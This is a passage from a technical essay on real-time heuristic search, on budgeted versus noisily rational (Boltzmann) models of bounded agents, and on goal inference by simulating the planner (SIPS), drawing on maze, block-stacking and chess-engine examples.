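L3 has only one neighbour, so there is no second way out and the stored value is infinite. The agent reaches G after five more moves along the right branch, for a total of twelve. The 2020 agent moved back and forth in this corridor forever with budgets of 2, 3 and 4, because it did not retain what it had found there.

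The stored values are useful only for this journey. S now has an infinite estimate although it is six steps from the goal, which would mislead an agent that set out from L1 the next day. Korf's second algorithm, Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), stores the lowest total instead of the second-lowest. If the original heuristic never overestimates, neither do the stored values. Korf proved that over repeated journeys they become exact along every optimal path if the agent picks its starting points at random from a fixed set and breaks ties at random. However, LRTA* is slower on the first journey. In the maze, it needs 12 moves if every tie is broken favourably and 24 if every tie is broken back toward the dead end.

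Neither algorithm can go round in circles forever. Each time the agent moves, the value it stores for the old state is at least the cost of the move plus the value of the new state, so it is higher than the value of the new state. Suppose the agent travels around a loop forever, and consider the state on the loop with the lowest value. The next state's value is at least as high, so the agent must raise the lowest value when it moves on. This happens on every trip around the loop, so the values on the loop grow without limit. Eventually a state outside the loop looks better, and the agent leaves.

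The proof requires a finite number of states, a positive cost for every action, finite heuristic values, and a goal that is reachable from every state. The heuristic values can be arbitrarily inaccurate. The reachability condition fails most easily in practice. In Doors, Keys & Gems, opening the wrong door can use up the only key that would have led to the gem, and the agent then can't reach it however much it learns. Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually reach the goal, with no bound on how long that takes.

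Korf measured how much deciding one move at a time lengthens solutions to sliding-tile puzzles, averaging over a thousand starting positions for each size. On the 8-tile puzzle, RTA* looked 10 moves ahead, generated 92 states per move, and took 42 moves, compared with 21 for the shortest solution. On the 15-tile puzzle, it looked 22 moves ahead, evaluated about 2,600 states per move, and took 106 moves instead of 53. On the 24-tile puzzle, it took about 400 moves. No one could compute the shortest solutions to that puzzle at the time, but Korf estimated their length at 100 moves. RTA*'s solutions were the first reported for the 24-tile puzzle by heuristic search.

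### The first step or the whole path

Koenig and Sun's later algorithm, Local Search Space Learning Real-Time A* (LSS-LRTA*), commits the agent to much more of its plan. It runs A* from the current state until it has examined a set number of states, then sends the agent to the most promising state still on the list. Before the next search, it works backwards from the states on the list and corrects the estimate for every state it has examined. Apart from small differences, this is the 2020 agent with a fixed budget and a memory. In the maze, with a budget of 3 and favourable ties, the agent walks to the end of the dead end, back to S, and then to G. It makes the same twelve moves as RTA* but searches only four times.

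*Metareasoning in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, 2015) presents programs that decide during the search when to stop searching and how much of the plan to carry out. They extend Dynamic f̂, a version of LSS-LRTA* that corrects the heuristic for its average error so far. One extension lets the agent stay where it is and keep searching. It estimates how likely further search is to make another action look better than the one that currently looks best, and by how much. The agent waits if the expected saving exceeds the time spent standing still.

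Suppose two routes look likely to take 20 and 21 minutes, and more search would typically shift each estimate by 2 minutes either way. If the shifts are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected saving from searching first is 0.7 minutes. An agent that needs a minute for the search should set off without it. If the typical shift is 4 minutes, the expected saving is 1.8 minutes and the agent should search.

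A second extension decides how much of the path to follow. It goes through the planned path and ends the commitment at the first fork where the same kind of estimate favours more thinking, after allowing for the search that the agent would have to repeat. O’Ceallaigh and Ruml tried each extension alone and both together on four mazes that they drew by hand. The agent could examine ten states in the time of one move. The figures are total times to the goal, thinking included, in units of one move:

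| Method | Nested dead ends | One long wall | Many small obstacles | Winding path with a way around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* (plans fully, then moves) | 166 | 102 | 29,578 | 177 |
| RTA* (one action) | 1,666 | 723 | 2,997 | 2,168 |
| LSS-LRTA* (whole path) | 3,500 | 523 | 3,195 | 382 |
| Dynamic f̂ (whole path) | 5,322 | 717 | 2,997 | 638 |
| Dynamic f̂, may think longer | 970 | 101 | 2,997 | 161 |
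| Dynamic f̂, may cut the path short | 4,238 | 441 | 2,997 | 4,794 |
| Dynamic f̂, may do both | 241 | 140 | 2,997 | 161 |

RTA* is faster than LSS-LRTA* in two mazes and slower in the other two, so neither fixed rule for commitment is always better. These two also differ in how much they learn from each search, so the rows for Dynamic f̂ make a cleaner comparison. They show that when to stop thinking mattered more in these mazes than how far to follow the plan. Letting the agent think longer cut the time by roughly 75% to 86% in three mazes and did not slow it in the fourth, where small obstacles made long deliberation pointless. Letting it cut the path short helped modestly in two mazes but made it more than seven times slower in the last.

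Each figure comes from a single maze designed to bring out a difference, so the sizes of the effects mean little. In larger tests, the agent that could both think longer and cut its path short did as well as or better than LSS-LRTA* and Dynamic f̂. Thinking longer helped most on the 15-tile puzzle, and cutting the path short helped most in a game of crossing traffic, where the agent cannot stand still. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml were surprised that the method worked so well, because the normal distribution they assumed described changes in the estimates very poorly.

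### Plans that settle a question

Commitment can also be useful because it saves the agent from reconsidering a question. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people plan in advance, rather than deciding what to do at each moment, because they have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. A cyclist who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train no longer has to compare it with the bus. The plan rules out an errand on the far side of town and leaves the smaller problem of how to reach the station by nine.

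Bratman's plans are partial because they fix an end and leave the means for later, whereas the 2020 agent's partial plans fix every step up to some intermediate state and nothing beyond it. Both kinds save effort only if the agent usually doesn't reconsider them. A cyclist who reconsidered her plan at every corner would have gained nothing by making it. One objection is that a stable plan can outlast the reasons for it. Bratman replied that a person needs good habits of reconsideration, and that such habits can be reasonable even if they sometimes lead the person to keep a plan that she would have dropped had she reconsidered it.

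How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast the world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and the agent scores by reaching them. Bold agents, which carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity, tended to do better when it changed fast.

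A small calculation with invented figures shows why. An agent needs one second to make a plan and four seconds for each move, and every new target is eight moves away. Targets vanish at random, and another appears at once. The bold agent takes 33 seconds per attempt and sometimes arrives to find nothing there. The cautious agent thinks before every move, so an undisturbed trip takes it 40 seconds, but it never walks far toward a target that has gone. A third agent checks after each move whether the target is still there, which costs it no time, and makes a new plan only if it is not. The average time per target reached is then:

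| Average life of a target | Bold | Cautious | Replans only when the target has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 seconds | 36 s | 42 s | 35 s |
| 40 seconds | 75 s | 73 s | 54 s |
| 20 seconds | 172 s | 144 s | 93 s |

The cautious agent has an advantage only when planning takes little time. If making a plan takes four seconds instead of one, and targets last 20 seconds on average, the bold agent needs 218 seconds per target and the cautious agent needs 571.

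The 2020 agent resembles the third one. It compares the present state with the state expected under its plan. A state includes everything that matters to the problem, so a door that someone else has locked at the far end of the maze is enough to trigger a new search. The agent doesn't have to gather information for this check because the model lets it see the whole state at every step. A person would have to go and look at the door, or find out on arrival.

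## How the model differs from optimal and noisily rational policies

The 2020 agent does not reconsider a partial plan while the world matches it, so one poor search can lead to several poor moves in a row. An optimal policy never makes a poor move. A noisily rational (Boltzmann) policy can, but it draws a new action in every state, so a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at the next more likely.

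### Detours, backtracking and wasted keys

In the maze with the dead end, a budgeted agent that draws B = 4 walks three cells to the end of the left corridor before it searches again. With r = 2 and q = 0.8, about one in twelve first searches has that budget. Each of the three moves left adds two steps to the journey, so a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 makes each one with probability 0.12 and walks straight to the end of the corridor about once in 590 attempts. A lower β makes the walk more likely, but never more than one in eight, which is the rate for an agent that moves at random and would blunder just as often everywhere else.

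Turning back also has different causes in the two models. A budgeted agent turns back because a new search has found something better behind it, usually at the end of a partial plan, and then it keeps going that way. A Boltzmann agent may step backwards by accident at any moment. An observer can therefore learn much more from a single backward step under the budgeted model than under the Boltzmann model.

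Some mistakes are permanent, such as using the only key on the wrong door in Doors, Keys & Gems. A budgeted agent may do this if its search budget runs out before it finds a second locked door farther along. A Boltzmann agent has already computed the value of every state, including those from which it can no longer reach the gem, so it wastes the key only because of randomness in how it chooses actions.

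### Two mazes with the same values

The budgeted agent also makes more mistakes where the search is harder, even if nothing else about the problem changes. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that prefers an orange exit to a blue one. The agent is placed in two mazes where the best route to the orange exit is equally long. It goes to the orange exit in the maze where the route is easy to find, and to the blue exit in the maze where the route is hard to find.

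The argument against the Boltzmann policy runs as follows:

1. The exits are worth the same to the agent in both mazes, and the best routes cost the same.
2. The first move toward each exit therefore has the same value in both mazes.
3. A Boltzmann policy's probabilities depend only on these values and on β.
4. With a single β, the policy must therefore set out for the orange exit equally often in both mazes.
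5. The agent sets out for the orange exit in one maze and for the blue exit in the other.
6. So no Boltzmann policy with a single β and a single set of rewards describes this agent.

An example shows how search accounts for the difference. Suppose the orange exit is worth 10 and lies six steps to the right, the blue exit is worth 6 and lies three steps to the left, and each step reduces the total by 1. Going right is then worth 4 and going left is worth 3. With β = 3, a Boltzmann agent goes right with probability 0.95.

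Suppose an agent examines the nearest cells first, stops after 15, and heads for the best exit it has found. If the two corridors have no side passages, the maze has ten cells and the agent finds both exits. If the right-hand corridor also has dead-end passages totalling 20 cells, all nearer to the start than the orange exit, that exit becomes the thirtieth cell in the search. The agent stops before reaching it and goes left. The Boltzmann agent still goes right with probability 0.95, because the dead ends don't change the value of either move.

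The Boltzmann policy does predict more errors in the second maze, because every side passage adds another chance of error. But these errors would be short detours on the way to the orange exit, so they would not explain why the agent heads for the blue exit from its first step.

### A different β or a different reward

Varying β without letting it go negative does not make the Boltzmann policy fit an agent that usually goes to the blue exit. Jacob and colleagues mention models that predict β from the current state or from the agent's past actions, and such a model could assign a low β to the maze with the side passages. But even at β = 0, the agent chooses each direction half the time, and no positive β makes the worse of two actions more likely than the better one. A negative β would fit, but it would describe an agent that prefers lower values.

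The reply works better for an agent that merely becomes erratic when the search gets hard, but the modeller still needs a way to set β. If the modeller fits β to each maze separately, the fitted values don't predict behaviour in a third maze. If the modeller calculates β from the number of cells the agent would have to examine, the model includes a search after all.

Another reply is that the agent wants something else. Perhaps it dislikes corridors with side passages, which would make going to the blue exit optimal. Behaviour alone cannot refute this. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) repeats a short proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the agent's planning procedure could be one that produces the observed actions whatever the reward is.

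The two explanations predict different responses to help. Jacob and colleagues suggest that someone who knew the agent's budget could help it with a hint at the start to move right. An agent that had failed to find the orange exit should take the hint, while an agent that disliked the corridor should ignore it. The mazes are a thought experiment, but an experimenter could try the hint.

Choosing the wrong explanation can also do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the student underestimated the work. A program that instead assumed a strong preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans,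 Stuhlmüller and Goodman, addresses the same problem for agents with false beliefs and changing preferences. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, people in their experiments spontaneously explained behaviour in these terms.

Shah and colleagues also had a neural network learn the planning procedure from examples, to avoid having to choose an explanation. This inferred rewards better than a wrong assumption did. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. Their result favours an explicit model of the planner, even a slightly wrong one, at least with the networks available in 2019.

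### Agents that see only nearby rewards

An older way to model limited planning is to assume that the agent ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a 2015 model by Evans and Goodman does this. Shah and colleagues do the same with one of their simulated agents, which goes straight to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away. This approach works well when rewards are plentiful, as they are for a shopper on a street full of shops.

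Limited lookahead fails when the only reward is at the goal. Suppose an agent at S in the dead-end maze looks five steps ahead. The goal is six steps away, so none of the paths it considers earns a reward, and it has no reason to prefer one direction. Adding a penalty for each step does not help, since all five-step paths receive the same total penalty. The budgeted agent does prefer some directions, because its heuristic ranks the places where a search might stop. The preference may be wrong, as it is in this maze, but it produces purposeful movement toward a distant goal.

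A horizon counted in steps also doesn't distinguish Jacob and colleagues' two mazes, because the orange exit is equally far away in both. The horizon is still useful to estimate. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a program that infers rewards from behaviour should learn the horizon together with the reward instead of taking it as given.

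### Inferring goals by simulating the planner

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built their agent so that a program could watch someone act and work out the person's goal. Write o₁…oₜ for the observations up to time t and p for a possible history of partial plans. The probability of a goal g is then

P(g | o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(g) Σ P(o₁…oₜ | p) P(p | g),

where the sum runs over all the plan histories p that the budgeted agent might have produced. There are far too many to list, so the team's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works with a sample. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal, the partial plans made so far, and the resulting states. It proceeds as follows:

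1. It draws a goal for each hypothesis and gives all the hypotheses equal weight.
2. When a new observation arrives, it runs the agent's plan update for each hypothesis.
3. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation, given the state that the hypothesis predicts.
4. It adds up the weights for each goal. The goal's share of the total is its estimated probability.
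5. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, it resamples, copying the heavy ones and dropping the light ones.

The second step saves most of the computation. An observer with a Boltzmann model needs a complete policy for every possible goal before it can evaluate the first action. SIPS plans only as far as its imagined agents do, and only when they reach the end of their current plans.

The third step uses the observation noise in the agent model. A planned action is certain once the plan exists, so without noise any hypothesis that differed from the real path by one cell would get zero weight. SIPS models each observed coordinate as having a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25 cells. A hypothesis that is one cell off then gets about 3,000 (exp(8)) times less weight than one that is exactly right. This is still close to zero, so a small sample can soon run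 out of good hypotheses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added a repair step, called rejuvenation, for difficult cases. Sometimes it proposes a new goal, favouring goals that the heuristic estimates are close to the agent's current state, so a goal that SIPS dropped earlier can return. Other times it finds roughly where a hypothetical path diverged from the agent's real one and plans again from there. SIPS then uses a standard acceptance rule to decide whether to keep the change. The researchers found this step necessary for highly suboptimal and failed plans, but slow and hard to tune, and they left it out of their tests of accuracy and speed.

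### Comparison with human judgments

In a pilot study, eight people (five, according to the supplement) watched ten trajectories in Doors, Keys & Gems and judged every six steps which of three gems the agent wanted. Six of the trajectories were suboptimal or ended in failure. SIPS's inferences correlated with the average human judgment at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for an observer that assumed a Boltzmann policy.

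In one trajectory, the agent picks up a key, passes a second key, opens a door on the way to the yellow gem, and then turns back for the second key, which it needs for the blue gem. People and SIPS both rated yellow the most likely goal at first and switched to blue when the agent turned back. The Boltzmann observer continued to favour yellow because it treated the steps back as accidents. In another trajectory, the agent ignores two keys it will need and uses its only key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem. SIPS came to rate blue the most likely goal and continued to do so after the gem was out of reach, while the Boltzmann observer favoured red throughout.

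The settings of the Boltzmann observer explain part of this gap. It used a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and, for these comparisons, β = 5. Ten steps from the goal, the best action is worth 0.9^9 = 0.39, and a step in the wrong direction, which delays the goal by two steps, is worth 0.9^11 = 0.31. The odds in favour of the best action are therefore only 1.4 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 five steps from the goal. As a result, when the agent makes a move that is equally sensible for a near goal and a far one, this observer shifts probability toward the near one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attributed some of the misplaced confidence in the red gem to this effect.

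Alanqary and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2021. Their Boltzmann agent was penalised one unit for each action, which removes the bias toward near goals, and they fitted every model's settings to the human judgments. They showed 16 trajectories in the gem maze to 20 people and analysed the answers of 18. The full model, which combines limited search with occasional errors in carrying out actions, correlated with the human judgments at 0.87. It also matched people best on the trajectories with failures and on those with backtracking.

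The team then removed one source of error at a time. The model did much worse on mistaken plans without limited search, and much worse on mistaken actions without slips. On trajectories where the agent had taken only a few mistaken actions, the models with only action noise did slightly better than the full model, so the Boltzmann policy accounts well for slips.

The full model also explained human judgments better than the alternatives in a second experiment, where 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks. In one trajectory, the agent spelled "paer" and later corrected it to "pear". People recognised the word as soon as all four letters were in the stack, even though they were in the wrong order. Like the 2024 block-stacking study, these experiments are only indirect evidence of how people plan their own actions.

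### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first, using optimal and suboptimal trajectories in four domains. They tested two versions of the Boltzmann observer. One estimated its values by sampling states at random. The other sampled only states from the test trajectories, which it received in advance. A real observer could not do this while watching, but the second version shows how well a Boltzmann policy does when computing the values is not the obstacle.

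| Domain (number of goals) | Observer | Correct after ¼ of the actions | Correct after ¾ | Probability given to the true goal after ¾ | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | SIPS | 53% | 67% | 0.62 | 2.55 |
| | Boltzmann, random states | 33% | 92% | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| | Boltzmann, trajectories in advance | 42% | 86% | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3) | SIPS | 74% | 74% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
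| | Boltzmann, random states | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 154 |
| | Boltzmann, trajectories in advance | 44% | 80% | 0.42 | 7.01 |
| Block Words (5) | SIPS | 78% | 91% | 0.90 | 4.15 |
| | Boltzmann, random states | 42% | 56% | 0.21 | 63.6 |
| | Boltzmann, trajectories in advance | 73% | 96% | 0.45 | 2.12 |
| Intrusion Detection (20) | SIPS | 65% | 87% | 0.87 | 28.0 |
| | Boltzmann, random states | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 1,069 |
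| | Boltzmann, trajectories in advance | 94% | 100% | 0.53 | 6.00 |

SIPS easily outperformed the version that sampled at random in every domain except the small taxi domain. In the gem maze and the intrusion problem, that version did no better than guessing. These results show how hard the values are to compute, but they give little evidence about which model describes the agent better.

The version given the trajectories in advance is the better test of the models. Once three quarters of the actions were visible, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains, and it was faster in three. SIPS did better early on in three domains, and outside the taxi domain it assigned the true goal a much higher probability. This difference comes partly from SIPS's agent model, in which a few actions can reveal a whole plan, and partly from the Boltzmann observer's setting of β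 = 1 in these tests, at which the odds for the right action ten steps from the goal are only 1.08 to 1.

A third method, plan recognition as planning, did better still. Based on work by Ramírez and Geffner, it compares the length of the shortest plan for each goal with the length of the shortest plan that includes the agent's past actions. The probability of a goal falls exponentially with the difference. If each extra step divides the probability by e, a six-step detour makes a goal about 400 times less likely. The method therefore recovers slowly when an agent turns back, and it fails after an irreversible mistake leaves no plan for the true goal. In the example with the wasted key, it eventually gave all three gems the same probability.

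But on the suboptimal trajectories, after three quarters of the actions, the older method ranked the true goal first 83% of the time in the gem maze, compared with 70% for SIPS. It did so 100% of the time in the other three domains, where SIPS reached 67% for the taxi, 97% for Block Words and 80% for the intrusion problem. The older method took three to twelve times as long per step as SIPS.

This result is odd, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated those trajectories with the budgeted agent, using the same r, q and τ that SIPS assumed. No method can identify the goal more often, on average, than an exact calculation with the true model. Unless the difference is due to chance, SIPS must have lost accuracy by using only ten hypotheses per goal. A high score in goal recognition is weak evidence for a model of the agent, because a method that assumes near-optimal plans can identify a budgeted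 planner's goal most of the time, at least where the planner cannot get permanently stuck.

### Observers with the wrong model

The conference reviewers of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected that testing SIPS on data from its own agent model was circular. One compared it to generating data from a statistical model, fitting the same model to the data, and concluding that no other model is needed. Another pointed out that a real planner might have limited memory and keep only a few states on its list. A third wanted trajectories from an error-prone agent instead of hand-made examples of failure, and saw no good reason for the negative binomial budget. This reviewer also suspected that the randomised A* could loop. The agent as a whole can loop, as in the dead-end maze, although a single search does not.

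In response, the team tested SIPS on behaviour from agents that did not fit its assumptions. SIPS assumed r = 2, q = 0.95 and τ = 0.1 throughout. The figures show how often it ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions:

| Source of the behaviour | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeted agent as assumed | 73% | 87% |
| r = 1 | 60% | 90% |
| r = 4 | 73% | 90% |
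| q = 0.9 | 60% | 83% |
| q = 0.8 | 53% | 70% |
| τ = 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| τ = 0.02 | 77% | 87% |
| Different heuristic | 90% | 43% |
| Boltzmann agent, β = 50 | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal agent | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

Accuracy fell most when the agent planned badly. The agent's behaviour was then more erratic and SIPS had the wrong settings, and either could explain the drop. The supplement separates the two explanations in some cases. In the gem maze with q = 0.8, giving SIPS the correct value raised accuracy from 53% to 73%, so the wrong setting accounted for most or all of the loss.

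The heuristic mattered more than any other setting. In the gem maze, SIPS assumed that the agent used the straight-line estimate. When the agent instead used a better heuristic that took account of walls, its goals were easier to infer despite the mismatch. In Block Words, the different heuristic only counted the goal's unmet conditions, which gives a search little guidance. Even an observer that correctly assumed this heuristic identified the goal only 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left open whether an observer needs a good model of someone's heuristic to infer that person's goals.

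The results for people are encouraging but limited. Each of the five participants supplied 30 trajectories across the two domains, and the program recorded a sequence once the person had reached the goal. The data therefore seem to leave out the irreversible failures that the model was designed to explain. One reviewer asked whether the participants had made mistakes and backtracked, or had found nearly optimal plans because the problems were easy. Several reviewers raised their scores, and the area chair recommended acceptance but asked Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to state plainly that the method may go wrong when the real planner differs from the assumed one.

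### Goal recognition in 2025 and 2026

Later work has found the same weakness in other methods. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that heuristic-search planners produced the field's standard test data. They generated five different plans for each goal and tested a leading recogniser, which looks for facts that any plan for a goal must bring about. In one block-stacking problem with half the actions hidden, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

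Across the whole dataset, they measured precision, the share of the recogniser's chosen goals that were correct, and counted a goal as recognised only if the program succeeded on enough of its five plans:

| Share of actions visible | Precision, success on at least one plan | Precision, success on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

The numbers fall from one column to the other partly because five successes are harder to achieve than one. But the table also shows that when many actions are hidden, whether the recogniser finds a goal often depends on which plan the agent chose. The plans varied, but they came from a planner that lists the best solutions to a problem, not from a bounded agent. Goals might be harder to recognise from the plans of short-sighted agents.

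Most methods still measure how close an agent comes to the best plan. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) defines the most rational plan as the optimal one, and treats a goal as less probable the higher the cost of reaching it through the observed actions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses Boltzmann formulas for both the choice of a plan and the movements that carry it out. After a robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, a vision-language model proposes short programs that might describe the intention, and a planner scores how rational the demonstration would be under each.

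The method raised the robot's success rate in new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and by 28 after three, compared with systems that planned with a vision-language model but did not score rationality in this way. The planner has a computing budget, but the scores come from costs, as in any Boltzmann model. The experiment therefore shows that assuming some rationality helps, but it does not test whether a budgeted search would describe the demonstrator better.

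Other work removes the fixed list of goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named as a limitation in 2020. In their 2024 block-stacking study, the observer proposed goals from what it saw, so an "i" on top of an "n" could suggest the word "pink". *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents BALI, a system that combines a person's actions with language. In simulations where the robot did not know the possible goals, BALI's first guess was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% of an earlier Bayesian method that used language. But the true goal was among BALI's top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the earlier method, and mistakes per interaction fell from 13.4 to 4.9.

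Goal recognition can also guide planning. In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) treat each unfinished path in a search as an agent's behaviour and estimate how likely that agent is to be heading for the goal. The search then extends the paths with the highest estimates. Two heuristics based on this idea improved some of the best existing planners. In the theory behind them, the planner judges each path against a sample of complete plans. A larger sample can shorten the solution and never lengthens it, but it increases the number of states the search must examine in the worst case.

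## Search competence and search effort as two kinds of boundedness

In a June 2020 comment on a forum post about bounded agents with goals, Tan Zhi-Xuan pointed out that an agent with both a heuristic and a budget can fall short in at least two ways, which correspond roughly to competence and effort. A skilled searcher may spend little time searching, and a poor one may search long enough to find the right answer anyway. A noisily rational (Boltzmann) policy cannot represent this difference because its single parameter, β, covers every reason for choosing badly. The comment left both notions informal, but they can be defined using the model's parameters.

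### Two definitions

Search effort is how much search the agent does before acting. In the 2020 model, this is the budget B, which depends on the parameters r and q.

Search competence is how well the search turns a given budget into progress. Write d(s) for the true cost of reaching the goal from state s. If a search starts at s and its plan ends at e, the agent's progress is

d(s) − d(e).

Competence at budget B is then the agent's average progress over the problems it faces when every search has that budget. This definition works as long as the agent cannot get permanently stuck, since d(e) would be infinite if it did. In the model, competence depends on the heuristic h, the search noise τ, and details such as how the search breaks ties.

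### The maze with an accurate heuristic

In the maze with the dead end, the straight-line heuristic is exact for the right branch, but it gives the dead-end cells L1, L2 and L3 the values 3, 2 and 1. Their true distances from the goal are 7, 8 and 9. Suppose the agent uses the true distances everywhere and still has a budget of 3. From S, the cell R1 now has an f of 6 and L1 has an f of 8, so the search examines S, R1 and R2, and the agent walks to R2. The second search takes it to R4, and the third finds G. The four combinations of heuristic and budget compare as follows, without search noise:

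| Heuristic | B | Searches | States examined in total | Moves to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 3 | No end | No end | Never arrives |
| Straight-line | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Accurate | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Accurate | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Either a better heuristic or a larger budget is enough to get the agent to G by the shortest route. In the last row, the search finds the whole route after examining 7 states and leaves the rest of its budget unused. The agent in the third row has a smaller budget but examines more states in total, because each new search starts by examining the agent's current cell again.

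The straight-line search examines the whole dead end because A* always examines the state with the lowest f next. Fukunaga (2026) notes in _Expansion Counts under Standard A* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau_ that A* must examine every state whose f is below the cost of the best route before it can finish. The best route costs 6, and the straight-line heuristic gives every cell in the dead end an f of 4. A dead end with n such cells therefore adds n states to the search, for a total of 7 + n. With the accurate heuristic, the three cells have f values of 8, 10 and 12, so the search never examines them.

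If a cell's f equals the cost of the best route, tie-breaking decides whether the search examines it. Fukunaga drew a small grid with a corridor to the goal and a dead end, in which every open cell has the same f. Two searches with the same heuristic differed only in whether they took the older or the newer of two tied states. One examined 10 states and the other 27, and swapping the grid's rows and columns reversed the result. Competence therefore depends on more than the heuristic's accuracy. Fukunaga also cites a 2010 result by Holte that a more accurate heuristic need not reduce the number of states A* examines.

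### What more time does

The next table shows the progress of the first plan from S at each budget. The last column is for a blind search, which sets h to zero everywhere and so examines the nearest cells first. Its figures are averages over random tie-breaking.

| B | Accurate | Straight-line | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | +4 | +1 | 0 |
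| 6 | +5 | +2 | 0 |
| 7 | +6 | +3 | 0 |
| 8 | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| 9 | +6 | +5 | +5 |
| 10 | +6 | +6 | +6 |

A tester can separate the two kinds of boundedness by giving the agent a little more time. An agent that is short of effort improves at once. With the accurate heuristic, each extra state in the budget gains the agent a step until the plan reaches the goal. An agent that is short of competence needs far more time or a better heuristic. As the budget B rises from 2 to 4, each extra state sets the straight-line agent back a step. If the dead end had n cells, this agent would need a budget of at least n + 2 before its first plan led to the right.

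The result of this test depends on the agent's starting budget. At B = 5, the straight-line agent also gains a step with each extra state. A tester who tried only budgets of 5 and 6 would conclude that the agent lacked search effort.

A heuristic can also be worse than none. With B = 3, the blind agent wanders at random and reaches G after 51 moves on average, while the straight-line agent never arrives. With budgets from 5 to 7, the straight-line agent's first plan is better than the blind agent's average, so neither agent is more competent at every budget. Search noise can also help or hurt, because it makes the search rely less on the heuristic. With B = 3, raising τ from 0 to 1 reduces the average progress of the accurate agent's first plan from 2 steps to 1.6, but improves the straight-line agent's from −2 to −1.5.

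Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested two chess programs on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position in which White can force a win, but only by giving up a knight when already behind in material. Stockfish, which examines enormous numbers of positions quickly, did not have the winning first move among its top five after 77 seconds, but ranked it first after 18 minutes.

Leela Chess Zero examines far fewer positions than Stockfish and evaluates each with a large neural network. On a slightly corrected version of the puzzle, with a forced checkmate in 15 moves, it had not found the solution after searching 60 million positions. Its network gave the winning move a probability of 7.4%, compared with 15.8% for a capture, and 92.5% of the search went into positions that followed the capture. Given the first move, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish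 needed about 500 million from the same point.

On this puzzle, Stockfish mainly lacked search effort, and Leela mainly lacked competence. But Stockfish was slow partly because its rules make it search unpromising moves less deeply, which is also a matter of competence. The hint pointed Leela in the right direction but also shortened the problem by one move, and Leela might have found the solution without the hint in a longer search.

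*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a related pattern in planners that use a neural network to predict the results of their actions. In a task called TwoRoom, extra time rescued a planner that was running out of it but barely helped planners that were heading the wrong way. The planners used this time to take more steps, so the result supports the test only by analogy.

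### The unit of effort

Whether Stockfish or Leela made the greater effort on the corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle depends on whether effort is measured in positions examined or computing power used. Stockfish solved the puzzle after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions, about 32 times as many as Leela had examined when it failed. But Leela's network takes much longer to evaluate each position. In a 2021 computer-chess tournament, whose choice of hardware Maharaj and colleagues consider fair, Stockfish examined about a thousand positions for every one of Leela's. At that rate, Leela used 34 times as much computing power on the puzzle as Stockfish.

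The same problem arises in any comparison at equal thinking time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a match in which Stockfish and AlphaZero, the program whose design Leela copies, each had one minute per move. AlphaZero won, although it searched 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million. The two programs spent equal effort in seconds, so by that measure AlphaZero was the more competent searcher. Its advantage in competence is larger if effort is measured in positions, because it searched only about a nine-hundredth as many.

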